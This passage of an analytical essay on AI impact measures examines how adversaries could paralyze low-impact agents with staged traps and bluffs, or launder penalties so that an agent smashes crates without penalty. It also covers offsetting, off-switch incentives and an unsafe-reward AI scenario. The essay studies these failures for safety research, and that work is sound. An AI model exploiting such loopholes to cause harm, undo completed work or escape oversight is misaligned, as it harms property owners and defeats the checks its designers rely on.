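So far, the adversary has had to arrange a large difference between the two branches. In the version of attainable utility that Turner and colleagues tested, the penalty is that difference divided by what the agent could attain after doing nothing. The adversary can therefore also raise the penalty by locking away tools and rooms, which shrinks the divisor. Cutting the divisor from 10 to 2 multiplies the penalty for the same difference by five.

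Whether this paralyzes the agent depends on λ, the scale that multiplies the fraction. In one special case in the experiments, the threshold was λ = 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, and the agent could then achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the fraction was 1 and the final step was worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. At the default λ of 0.67, it could still gain 0.33 by reaching it.

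The same arithmetic limits the attack. If auxiliary rewards are never negative, an action can lose at most all of the attainable value, so the fraction for a loss cannot exceed 1. At a λ of 0.67, the penalty for a single loss therefore cannot outweigh a reward of 1, however small the divisor. But the penalties for successive steps add up. Suppose a task with a reward of 1 takes four moves, the run continues afterwards, and each move lowers attainable value by 1 point compared with waiting. Ignoring discounting, the results are as follows.

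| Attainable total after waiting | Penalty per move | Penalty for the task | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.335 | 1.34 | −0.34 |

Gains, which this measure also penalizes, have no such limit. An adversary could lock the tools behind the gate that the robot has to open and set a timer to seal the gate permanently at nine o'clock. If the robot waits, its attainable total is 2. If it opens the gate in time, the total is 10. The fraction is 8/2, or 4, and the penalty at a λ of 0.67 is 2.68, far more than the reward. Nothing breaks whether the robot waits or opens the gate. The deadline is essential because if the robot could open the gate just as easily later, waiting would barely reduce its attainable total and the penalty would stay close to zero.

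### Measuring impact in paperclips

Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. *Towards a New Impact Measure* works this out in detail. The reference action is to signal a small machine, which uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent estimates the impact of doing so, called the impact unit, and scores a plan as

task utility − the sum, over the plan's actions, of penalty ÷ (N × impact unit)

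where N is the number of units the designers allow. Task utility lies between 0 and 1, as does the unscaled penalty for any one action.

Turner proves that the agent will not take an action if the best plan beginning with it has a lower expected score than doing nothing. The agent therefore never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1, because the reward for a task is at most 1 and doing nothing scores at least 0. In the warehouse, an adversary has to know the reward for a delivery to work out how many crates to rig. Against this agent, they only have to stage more than N units of impact, whatever the task is, so a lower N makes the agent easier to paralyze as well as safer in ordinary use. If the designers have allowed a hundred paperclips' worth of impact, for example, the adversary needs a trap with slightly more impact than that.

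One of Turner's examples shows how sensitive the result is to the unit. An agent wants to paint a square by knocking over a bucket. It has four auxiliary goals, and spilling the paint rules out one of them, so the penalty is 1/4. With N = 1 and a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5. The plan scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent spills the paint. If somebody reduced the unit to 0.2, the scaled penalty would be 1.25 and the plan would score −0.25, so the agent would do nothing.

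An adversary might reduce the unit by connecting the paperclip machine to a plentiful supply of wire and power, so that making a clip uses up almost nothing the agent could have used elsewhere. Two safeguards Turner suggests would help the adversary. The first takes the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, and the second then takes the smallest nonzero unit the agent has ever calculated. Both prevent an unexpectedly large unit from loosening the budget. But because the unit can only go down, one low reading would tighten the budget permanently, even if the adversary had access to the machine for only a minute.

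Another safeguard stops the agent from enlarging its own budget by giving a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Somebody could therefore wire the gate to the machine's power supply so that opening the gate makes paperclips harder to produce. The agent would then never open the gate, because it would expect doing so to increase the unit.

The unit can also fall to zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the rule then gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01, and the agent stops. Turner proves that this happens if the agent is certain that, whatever it does, it will be shut down by the end of its planning period. A shut-down agent can achieve nothing, so no action makes a long-term difference, and the long-term unit is zero. The same rule stops an imaginary agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe, because it could reverse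 anything, so even making a paperclip would have no impact.

A forged decommissioning notice would probably trigger this rule only in software that rounds very small numbers to zero. The proof requires certainty, and an agent that puts the chance of shutdown at 99.9% still has a small positive unit. Turner suggests that the agent should signal when it enters this state so that people can take it offline at once. That is sensible if the measure has failed, but a saboteur would also want the agent taken offline.

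A possible shutdown may be a more serious weakness than a certain one. Suppose N times the unit is 0.001, and a loose cable by the gate gives the robot a 1 in 500 chance of losing power for good if it drives through. If the robot could achieve nearly all of its auxiliary goals with power and none without it, the penalty is about 0.002. Dividing by 0.001 gives a scaled penalty of about 2, so the robot stays in its dock. Turner notes that most actions slightly change the chance of shutdown, and lists the resulting noise in the penalty as an open problem. An adversary could add to that noise wherever they want the robot to stop.

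### Surroundings that amplify every movement

Some environments will stop a low-impact agent from acting even without an adversary. Lindner and colleagues describe an "inaction incentive" in chaotic environments, where a small disturbance now leads to a very different state later. Both inaction baselines heavily penalize almost everything the agent does there, because the resulting state is so different from the one inaction would have led to.

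An environment that reacts violently to a typical action, such as moving, prevents an agent from doing its normal work, while a violent reaction to an atypical action, such as firing an onboard weapon, hardly limits that work. An adversary would therefore tie the disturbance to something the robot does in every task, like turning its wheels.

For instance, they could balance a steel ball on a ridge above four red crates on the left and four blue crates on the right. At noon a timer nudges the ball, and vibrations in the floor determine which way it rolls. Suppose it will roll left if the robot stays in its dock and right if the robot makes a delivery. Four crates break in either case. But the blue crates are broken if the robot makes the delivery and whole in the baseline, so the penalty is 12 and the delivery is worth −2.

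This trap works only on a robot that can predict where the ball will go. Suppose the penalty for each crate is 3 times the increase in its chance of breaking. The robot believes with confidence c that the ball will go left if the robot stays idle and right if it makes a delivery. Making the delivery then raises each blue crate's chance of breaking from 1 − c to c.

| Confidence in the prediction | Penalty | Value of the delivery |
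|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 75% | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 12 | −2 |

A robot that cannot predict the ball at all works normally, but one that predicts it very well stays at home. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about agents with powerful physics simulators. They advise against weakening an agent's predictions, because it needs them to avoid real damage.

Better prediction also gives the robot a way to act without the penalty, which they do not discuss. It could search for a slightly slower start or a different turn that sends the ball left, as in the baseline. If each variation has an even chance of doing so, the robot will soon find one. With ten such ridges, each behaving independently, only one variation in 1,024 would match the baseline everywhere, and a single mismatch adds a penalty of 12. To keep a capable robot from acting, the adversary has to add ridges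 faster than the robot can search through alternatives.

Describing the world more coarsely would defeat this trap. If the measure counted only the total number of broken crates, both branches would have four and the penalty would be zero. The adversary could respond by removing one stack, so that the ball breaks either four crates or none, but then moving would sometimes save crates and the attack would become unreliable. Lindner and colleagues warn that chaos can also affect coarse features, such as the weather, and that an advanced system may choose its own features.

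Naiff and Goel propose counting only predictable impact. They observe that lifting a finger could eventually alter the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and change who is born, and that nobody wants an agent to take such effects into account. Their proposal excludes these effects, but it would not help with the ball, because the robot can predict what the ball will do. More effects also become predictable as the agent's model improves.

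Lowering the scale will get a paralyzed agent moving again, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it may then cause real side effects, because the measure does not distinguish them from chaotic changes. An adversary could exploit this to make the robot careless throughout the building without touching its software. Suppose twelve crates hang over the gate and the robot has not moved for a week. To get it through, the designers must bring β below 10/12. If they choose 0.8, a delivery through the gate is worth 10 − 9.6 = 0.4. But at this β, the robot would also crush the single crate that sticks out into the short aisle, since 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 is more than the 9 it gets for going around.

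Automatic tuning might avoid some of this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the fixed λ with a weight that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Such a guarantee should stop a frustrated designer from loosening the penalty too far, but it would do less to prevent paralysis, because an agent that does nothing presumably commits few violations.

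A milder version of the trade-off appears in agents built on large language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that could grant one team favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team cut harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The requesting team's success fell by the same 7 percentage points. The penalty targeted one known kind of harm and nobody was trying to exploit it, so these figures don't measure how many more favours an attacker could make the agents refuse.

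### Real traps and bluffs

If the wire at the gate is real, the robot is right to predict that four crates will fall. Refusing may then be the right choice, provided that the crates matter more to their owner than the delivery does. The penalty can't be used to decide this, because it doesn't depend on what the crates contain. A robot that could call the manager to have the wire cut would do better than one that could only refuse. Cutting the wire breaks no crates, so the warehouse rule would not penalize the call, and the robot could then make its delivery for the full 10. Whether it is wise for the robot to become known for giving in to such arrangements is a separate question, particularly if a person is threatening the harm.

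If the wire is attached to nothing, the robot gains nothing by refusing. The impact measure still works as designed, but the robot's model of the world is wrong. Bluffs are a serious possibility outside the laboratory. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the agent must observe the state of its environment, and in open-ended surroundings it can do so only partly. A robot that cannot see where the wire goes has to estimate how likely the threat is to be real.

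Let p be the robot's estimate of the chance that the trap is real. The delivery is worth 10 − 3kp on average, so the robot stays idle once p exceeds 10/(3k).

| Crates supposedly at risk | Belief needed to stop the robot |
|---|---|
| 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 40 | 8.3% |
| 400 | 0.83% |

A bluffer can make up for an implausible story by claiming greater damage, as long as the agent's belief in the story falls more slowly than the claimed damage grows. Turner argues that an agent whose total score has an upper bound is not vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which somebody gets the agent to act by promising an enormous reward at tiny odds. The upper bound does not protect the agent from someone who wants it to do nothing, because that person exaggerates the penalty instead of the reward. In Turner's proposal, the scaled penalty for one action can reach 1 ÷ (N × impact unit), which is 1,000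 if that product is 0.001. An agent is much harder to bluff when its impact measure has a low ceiling, as relative reachability does with a modest β.

One convincing cue may be enough to make doing nothing the agent's best choice. In another of Turner's examples, an agent initially puts the chance that a person will switch it off at 0.1%. When it sees the person getting the off switch ready, it becomes almost certain, and the scaled penalty for disabling the switch rises from 0.002 to about 1.9. The agent then leaves the switch alone, as the designers want, but a person who only pretended to reach for the switch would have the same effect. An agent that ignored such cues would be harder to bluff but also harder to turn off.

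A bluff can last because a paralyzed robot never opens the gate, so it never learns that no crates would fall. This depends on how the robot learns. The model-free agents of Turner and colleagues chose actions at random for their first 4,000 training episodes, and a robot trained this way would soon open the gate and expose the bluff. It would set off a real trap just as quickly, so few owners would let a working robot experiment like that. Looking behind the wall is a better test, unless the adversary has also put a wire on the inspection hatch.

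### When is a paralyzed robot safe?

Lindner and colleagues give a cleaning robot as an example of a machine that can usually do nothing safely. Its paralysis is fairly easy to detect because the floor stays dirty, and people can take over the cleaning while an engineer looks for the cause. When a machine steers or balances something, stopping can itself be dangerous.

Machines that can stop safely but do urgent work fall in between. Suppose the power fails in the warehouse's cold store, and the robot has to carry vaccines to a working refrigerator before noon. The usual four crates hang over the gate. The delivery is still worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot stays in its dock and the vaccines spoil. The robot receives no penalty for leaving them, because they spoil on the baseline branch too. It would receive no credit for saving them either, because the penalty can't be negative. Only the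 task reward can reflect the urgency, and the designers fixed that at 10 before anyone knew about the power failure. An adversary who can choose when to stage the harm will choose a day when the robot's work is urgent.

Systems that can refer a blocked action to a person do better, because the block does not have to end in inaction. In Chen's insurance scheme, the system either replaces a blocked action with a safe default or passes it to a person for approval. But an adversary could drain the scheme's budget. Before each action, the system calculates a cautious upper estimate of the loss and allows the action only if the remaining budget covers it. It then deducts the estimate, even if no loss follows.

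An agent with an impact budget of 100 can take 50 actions if each has an estimated impact of 2. If an adversary makes the surroundings look uncertain enough to raise each estimate to 20, the agent can take only five. After that, the system blocks every action with a positive estimate or sends it to a person. The adversary has paralyzed the agent without causing any loss, and a supervisor with hundreds of requests to review may start approving them unread.

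## When does a harm that was coming anyway become free to cause?

A paralyzed robot leaves the crates alone. But the inaction baselines can also let a robot smash them without penalty, if somebody arranges for the crates to be lost even when the robot does nothing.

Suppose five crates stand in the short aisle and the robot cannot get past without smashing all of them. The short route is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the long route 9, so the robot goes the long way. An adversary who wants the crates destroyed then promises to smash the same five whenever the robot stays idle. The crates are now broken in the baseline too, so the penalty disappears, the short route is worth its full 10, and the robot drives through them. In this attack, called penalty laundering, the adversary never has to smash anything, because the promise applies only if the robot stays idle.

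Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally, so the warehouse figures are again deductions from the published formulas. The robot's incentive to smash the crates is much stronger if the penalty uses an absolute difference. The long route then falls to 9 − 15 = −6, because it leaves five crates whole that are broken in the baseline. The robot would smash them even if the short route were worth only 1.

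It makes sense to waive the penalty when a loss would happen whatever the robot does. If the owner has arranged for a crusher to destroy the five crates at noon, a robot that crushes them at noon leaves nobody worse off. In the adversary's scheme, however, the crates would have survived if the robot had taken the long route. The baseline covers only the alternative in which the robot does nothing, so the adversary only has to ensure that the crates would be destroyed in that case.

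The robot must also believe the promise. If it thinks there is a probability p that the adversary would smash the crates, its penalty for smashing k of them is 3k(1 − p).

| Crates in the aisle | Belief needed if the long route is open | Belief needed if it is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 33% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 83% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 93% |

The greater the harm an adversary claims is coming anyway, the more convincing the claim has to be, because any doubt leaves part of a larger penalty in place. A bluff meant to paralyze the robot doesn't have this limit. Blocking the long aisle with a pallet would help the adversary more than threatening a greater harm.

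### How early can the robot strike?

The starting-state baseline still penalizes the robot for smashing crates that the adversary would have smashed anyway, because the crates were whole at the start. With the inaction baseline, the robot has to time its collision carefully to avoid a penalty. If the penalty is applied at every step, smashing the crates one step before the adversary would have incurs a penalty of 15, far more than the robot gains from the shortcut.

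The stepwise baseline with discounted rollouts is much more forgiving. Suppose the adversary would smash the crates m steps from now. The two branches then differ for m steps and agree ever after. In the rollout formula of Krakovna and colleagues, a difference confined to the first m steps has a weight of 1 − γᵐ. With a discount of 0.99, the remaining penalty is

15 · (1 − 0.99ᵐ)

| Steps early | Remaining penalty | Value of the short route |
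|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 9.70 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 9.12 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 8.98 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 8.57 |

The long route is worth 9, so laundering works up to six steps ahead. If the long aisle is blocked, it works up to 109 steps ahead, because the short route then only has to be worth more than standing idle.

How early the robot can smash the crates depends on the discount. At 0.9, smashing them even one step early incurs a penalty of 1.5, so the robot takes the long route. At 0.999, it can smash them 68 steps early. Designers who want to catch damage far in the future would choose a discount close to 1, but that also makes the penalty for a short-lived difference between the branches very small. Turner and colleagues instead compare the branches at a single later moment. Under their rule, the robot can smash the crates at any time without penalty, provided that the adversary's promised date falls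 before that moment.

### The future-tasks method

Designers had a good reason to exempt losses that would happen anyway, and the future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues makes that reason precise. The method adds an auxiliary reward to the task reward for keeping later tasks achievable. Each later task is to reach some goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent would need N steps to reach it, the task contributes γᴺ, which is close to 1 for a nearby goal and 0 for an unreachable one.

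On its own, this reward leads to interference, as in the sushi restaurant. To define the fault exactly, the researchers set the task reward to zero and look at what remains. Let W(π) be the total discounted auxiliary reward that a policy π collects from the start, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if

W(π) > W(π′) for some policy π

Their smallest example has two states. By default the agent moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never return. Staying in x₀ keeps both states within reach, so for most distributions of later tasks the agent does better by resisting the default.

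They remove this incentive with a filter. The agent simulates a second world in which the baseline policy has run since the start. For each later task, it imagines one agent setting out from the real state and another from the simulated state, and it counts the task as done only when both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the task contributes

γ^max(N, N′)

A goal that would be out of reach by default has an infinite N′, so it contributes nothing whatever the agent does. The filter provably removes the interference incentive in deterministic worlds. Since max(N, N′) is at least N′, no policy can collect more for any task than the baseline policy does, so W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every π.

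This theorem covers an agent with no task, so it doesn't limit the damage an agent may do while performing one, and the filter removes the penalty for some of that damage. Suppose ten later tasks are equally likely, five of them need the crates in the short aisle, and the auxiliary reward is worth 20 if all ten remain achievable. Ignoring distances, the long route is worth 9 + 20 = 29 and the short route 10 + 10 = 20. Once the adversary has made their promise, the five tasks that need the crates drop out of both sums. The long route is then worth 19 and the short route still 20, so the robot takes the short route and smashes the crates.

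Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or sensible. Bad things may happen while the agent does nothing, but they are not its side effects because it does not cause them. That is true in the simulated world, where the adversary does the smashing, but the filter also exempts the robot when it does the smashing itself in the real world.

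A commenter on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, raised the related worry that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes not, so perhaps an impact measure should also assign a value to the baseline. Vika replied that this usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. Without that input, though, the measure cannot distinguish a loss that somebody staged from one that nobody could have prevented.

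### A second AI in the simulation

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022) describes an extreme case of the exemption. Schimpf and Fluri imagine a powerful AI that has an unsafe task reward and depends on the future-tasks method to stay harmless. Somebody will soon build a second AI that will wreck the Earth unless the first one prevents it. Even if the first AI succeeds, its simulation still follows a version of itself that did nothing, so the simulated Earth is wrecked and no reasonable goal can be achieved there. The auxiliary reward therefore drops to zero, and the first AI pursues its unsafe reward without restraint in the real world, which is still intact.

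Schimpf and Fluri call this a hypothesis and ran no experiments. The formula supports the core of it, since an infinite N′ cancels a task completely. They don't extend the argument to relative reachability, but Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic worlds their own method creates the same incentives as that measure. Relative reachability should therefore fail in the same way when it uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses.

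A distant disaster, however, hardly weakens the safeguard, because the auxiliary reward disappears only once the simulation reaches the disaster. Until then, the agent collects a fraction 1 − γ of that reward at every step. If the second AI strikes T steps from now, and the task is still running by then, damage done today keeps roughly 1 − γᵀ of its usual penalty. With a discount of 0.99, that is 10% for a disaster 10 steps away, 63% at 100 steps and 99% at 500 steps.

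The reward also probably doesn't fall exactly to zero. Schimpf and Fluri consider only reasonable goals, but the published method draws its goals from all possible states, including those of a wrecked Earth, which the simulated agent can still reach. The remaining auxiliary reward would then go to an agent that can also reach those states quickly, which seems worse than no reward at all.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from the sushi restaurant, where agents with the filter left the dish alone but had nothing to gain by disturbing it, because that meant taking a longer path. An easy test of laundering would be a grid in which the shortest path crosses the dish. According to the formula, the agent would disturb it.

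An adversary could exploit this without a rival AI, since a believable plan to burn down the warehouse if the robot stays idle would exempt every crate inside from the penalty. The method is particularly vulnerable to long-running plans because it simulates inaction from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline over the stepwise one, which can leave an agent with no reason to close a door it has opened. Schimpf and Fluri point out that errors build up over such a long simulation, so the robot may predict the default outcome poorly even if nobody is trying to deceive it.

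### When doing nothing is dangerous

A harm can go unpenalized without any threat if the agent would do damage by ceasing to act. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. It would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline, in which it stops steering, always contains a crash.

An adversary could create the same situation in the warehouse with a ramp where the robot needs power to stay in place. If doing nothing is equivalent to being switched off for a step, an idle robot rolls into whatever is at the bottom. The robot can therefore crush crates placed there without penalty for as long as it works on the ramp. The adversary doesn't have to convince the robot of anything, because the robot's own model of gravity predicts the collision. However, the ramp removes the penalty only for what a rolling robot would hit, whereas an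 adversary making a threat can name any crate in the building.

A better default would solve the coffee problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. TurnTrout, another commenter under Vika's post, proposed training a simpler policy and using its behaviour as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy (2021) for systems that can defer any decision to a person. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always defers. A supervisor who had to choose the robot's route would presumably choose the long one, so the five crates would again count as lost.

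Chen requires the default to preserve the intent of the action it replaces. For a delivery, the long route meets this requirement better than waiting in the dock, and with the long route as the default, smashing the crates incurs the full penalty of 15. But Chen's scheme penalizes an action only if its immediate outside effects differ from those of a null action. If the adversary promises to smash the crates at the same step when the robot would hit them, the effects don't differ, and the robot's action could escape the penalty before the safe default is considered.

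### Can the agent hide behind an asteroid?

Turner considered this kind of evasion while designing an early impact measure that compared individual changes in the world. The worry was that an agent could destroy whatever it liked if an asteroid was about to strike the Earth. Turner replied that the agent would escape the penalty only for effects on the same objects as the asteroid's, in the same way and at the same time step. This reply assumed that the agent could predict everything perfectly.

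This method handles coincidences well, because a robot that smashes the crates two minutes before a falling beam would have hit them still receives the full penalty. The method is weaker against an adversary, who can work out the robot's route and promise to hit the same crates at the moment the robot would reach them.

Whether the manner matches depends on how finely the measure describes the world. If it records only whether each crate is whole or broken, a crate broken by a hammer counts the same as one broken by a wheel. If it records where every splinter lands, the adversary can never match the robot, but small accidental differences would then add large penalties to ordinary deliveries too. The trap with the steel ball paralyzes the robot in this way. Counting only the total number of broken crates defeats that trap but makes laundering easier. The adversary could promise to smash five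 empty crates if the robot stays idle, and the robot could then smash five crates of glassware with zero penalty, because five crates are broken on either branch.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example of how totals conceal harm. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. The first treatment kills no one. Only comparing outcomes patient by patient reveals this difference, just as only comparing crate by crate protects the glassware.

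Turner's reply does not apply to the measures researchers later tested. Discounted rollouts require only an approximate match in time, as the six-step margin shows. Attainable utility does not compare objects at all, so two quite different disasters cancel out if they leave each auxiliary goal equally attainable.

### Harm without a difference

Philosophers call this difficulty the preemption problem. It arises from the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) states in *Harm*. On this account, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. That world serves as the baseline.

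Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robbery. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice's theft, so on this account she has not harmed him, which is hard to believe. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that can either bomb a camp or leave it alone. The drone mistakes a refugee camp for the camp of rebels who are about to massacre the refugees, and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing does not count as harm when compared with inaction.

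Counterfactual accounts of harm remain dominant. In a paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh writes that objections based on special cases have limited force against them. That may be fair in moral philosophy, where such cases are rare, but an adversary can create one whenever they need it.

Overdetermination is a variant in which both causes operate. If the robot and the adversary hit a crate at the same instant, and either blow would have broken it, the comparison counts neither as harmful, because the crate would have broken anyway. Some philosophers reply that the two events harm the owner together, though neither does so alone. Even if that is right, designers would still have to decide how much of the penalty to give the robot.

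Comparing an action with doing nothing solves one kind of preemption. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The spraying looks harmless compared with what the Joker would otherwise have done, but it is plainly harmful compared with leaving Batman alone. The philosopher Daniel Immerman has proposed a "worse than nothing" account of harm, but Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when an agent performs several actions at once. The driver with the coffee raises a similar problem, because the natural comparison is with someone who keeps driving and does not spill it. Comparing an action with the agent's own inaction also doesn't help when somebody else will step in as soon as the agent stops.

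### What the choice of default implies

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Their agent then maximizes utility minus λ times this harm. This is the same structure as a low-impact agent that counts only losses, except that the utility belongs to a particular person. They treat the default action as part of the question rather than assuming it is doing nothing. For a passing bystander, the natural default is to leave a patient untreated, while for a doctor who neglects the patient, it is the standard treatment. They offer no general method for choosing the default.

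In the warehouse, the choice determines whether laundering works.

| The smashing is compared with | The five crates there | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Broken by the adversary | 0 |
| Taking the long route | Whole | 15 |
| Doing nothing, with the adversary behaving as they actually did | Whole | 15 |

The last row applies the solution that Richens and colleagues give for the robbery. They imagine that Alice does not steal the clubs and that Eve still does what she actually did. Eve stole nothing, because Alice had already taken the clubs, so Bob keeps them in the comparison. Likewise, the adversary in the warehouse smashed nothing, so the crates are whole in the comparison and the robot gets the full penalty.

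The same rule would defeat a person who promises to smash crates as soon as the robot moves, because the smashing would appear on both sides of the comparison. It might not defeat a wire between a gate and a shelf, because the wire's effect is not another agent's decision. The rule also would not penalize the robot for persuading a forklift driver to crush the crates. Turner found the same weakness in the early design, which could exempt an agent from penalties for damage it got people to do.

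Richens and colleagues do not recommend the rule for every case. They compare a thief who takes one dollar from Bob, and so prevents a worse thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, while many would say that the shooter did not harm the captive. To get both verdicts, someone has to decide in each case whether the other person's reaction should count. A robot that breaks one crate to stop a fire from spreading should be judged like the shooter, but its formula cannot determine this.

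Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level and causes the worse outcome in place of a better one. Their test of causation can hold some actual facts fixed, so it handles preemption directly. Suppose the owner can expect to keep five whole crates. The robot's collision left the owner below that level. If we hold fixed the fact that the adversary never used the hammer, the crates would have stayed whole had the robot been idle. The robot therefore harmed the owner, whatever the adversary had promised.

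They also show how a short list of options can excuse harm. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. Bob insists on a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers to safety. Judged against the manufacturer's list, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Adding Bob's option removes that excuse. An impact measure that compares the short route only with doing nothing uses a list like the manufacturer's, and the owner of the crates would want to add the long route.

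The two groups disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, the comparison finds no harm, because following the guidelines is the obvious default. Inaction baselines likewise never penalize an idle robot. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone who wants to know whether the drug did harm should compare it with no treatment.

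In return, they argue that too many people count as causing harm under the rival definition. Suppose an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer did not. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue appears to succeed, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. An adversary could make every option look harmful in the same way by promising to smash crates whether the robot moved or stayed.

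The greater difficulty with using a default utility for a low-impact agent is that someone has to supply it. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing one and expect reasonable people to disagree. In their example, a waiter can expect a tip in the United States but not in Europe. Impact measures were meant to spare designers from listing every harm, and a list of what each person can reasonably expect would be at least as long.

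All of these rules also depend on what the adversary would have done, which nobody can observe once the robot has acted. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), which criticizes the medical use of the idea, notes that researchers can never see more than one of a patient's possible outcomes. Trials can show how often patients do badly under each treatment, but they can only put bounds on how many the treatment harmed. An auditor might learn more from the robot's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI's behaviour constrains how much harm it can expect from a decision, relative to a default one. That could show that the robot expected no harm from smashing the crates. But the owner could find out whether the adversary was bluffing only by leaving the robot in its dock and seeing whether the adversary carried out the threat.

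## How can a staged default make the agent undo good work or leave harm running?

A staged default can also affect what a robot does after it finishes the useful part of its job. With the inaction baseline, the robot may put a crate it has just saved back into danger. With the stepwise baseline, it may let damage it started continue, even when it could easily stop it.

The first of these is offsetting. Researchers have produced it in two small experiments, neither of which involved an adversary.

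### The vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase falls off and breaks. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and there is no penalty for moving. A good agent takes the vase off and stays put. An agent that offsets takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

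The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the inaction baseline, and the agent can receive a penalty for it at every remaining step. Putting the vase back ends the penalty, and the agent keeps its reward of 50 because the designers rewarded the act of rescuing the vase rather than its survival.

The results with the inaction baseline depended on the deviation measure.

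| Deviation measure | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Vase stays off | Vase goes back |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Vase stays off | Vase goes back |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | Vase goes back | Vase goes back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Not tested | Mixed |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Not tested | Vase goes back |

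Without discounting, the measures that count only losses don't penalize the rescue, because the agent can still put the vase back on the belt. With discounting, they penalize the extra steps needed to put it back. A measure that also counts gains penalizes the rescue because an agent with an intact vase can reach states that it couldn't reach if the vase were broken. The researchers thought the mixed result probably came from their algorithm failing to converge. With the other two baselines, every version kept the vase safe. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

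Turner and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward of 1. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to put the vase back when they used the inaction baseline, but attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did not. Turner and colleagues compare this behavior, called offsetting, to a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

### Rescue and return

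In the warehouse, an adversary could put a crate on a belt that leads to a crusher. Suppose the robot earns 10 for rescuing it, and an absolute-difference penalty costs 3 for each step on which the crate differs from the baseline. A rescue that lasts n steps is then worth 10 − 3n. If the robot keeps the crate safe for four steps, it ends up with −2. If it returns the crate to the belt after one step, it ends up with 7, which is also better than the 0 it would get for ignoring the crate. (This and the other warehouse examples below are deductions from the published formulas.)

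The crusher would have destroyed this crate anyway, so the adversary gains only if someone else would have saved it. A worker who sees the robot lift the crate off the belt will probably stop worrying about it, and the robot's log will record a successful rescue.

If the robot loses working time worth 5 by putting the crate back, it will do so only when that avoids at least two steps of penalty. An adversary would therefore stage the danger early in a shift. If the robot can't put the crate back, it will attempt the rescue only when three steps or fewer remain, and otherwise it will let the crate go into the crusher.

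The usual warehouse rule is safer here because it counts only losses, so it never penalizes a rescue. But the rescued crate remains broken in the inaction baseline for as long as the robot runs. If that crate stands in the short aisle a week later, the robot can crush it without penalty and earn 10 instead of 9. The adversary can therefore launder the penalty by endangering the crate only once, with a danger that the robot is certain to remove. The stepwise baseline protects the crate again as soon as it is safe, because the comparison then starts from a world in which the crate is whole.

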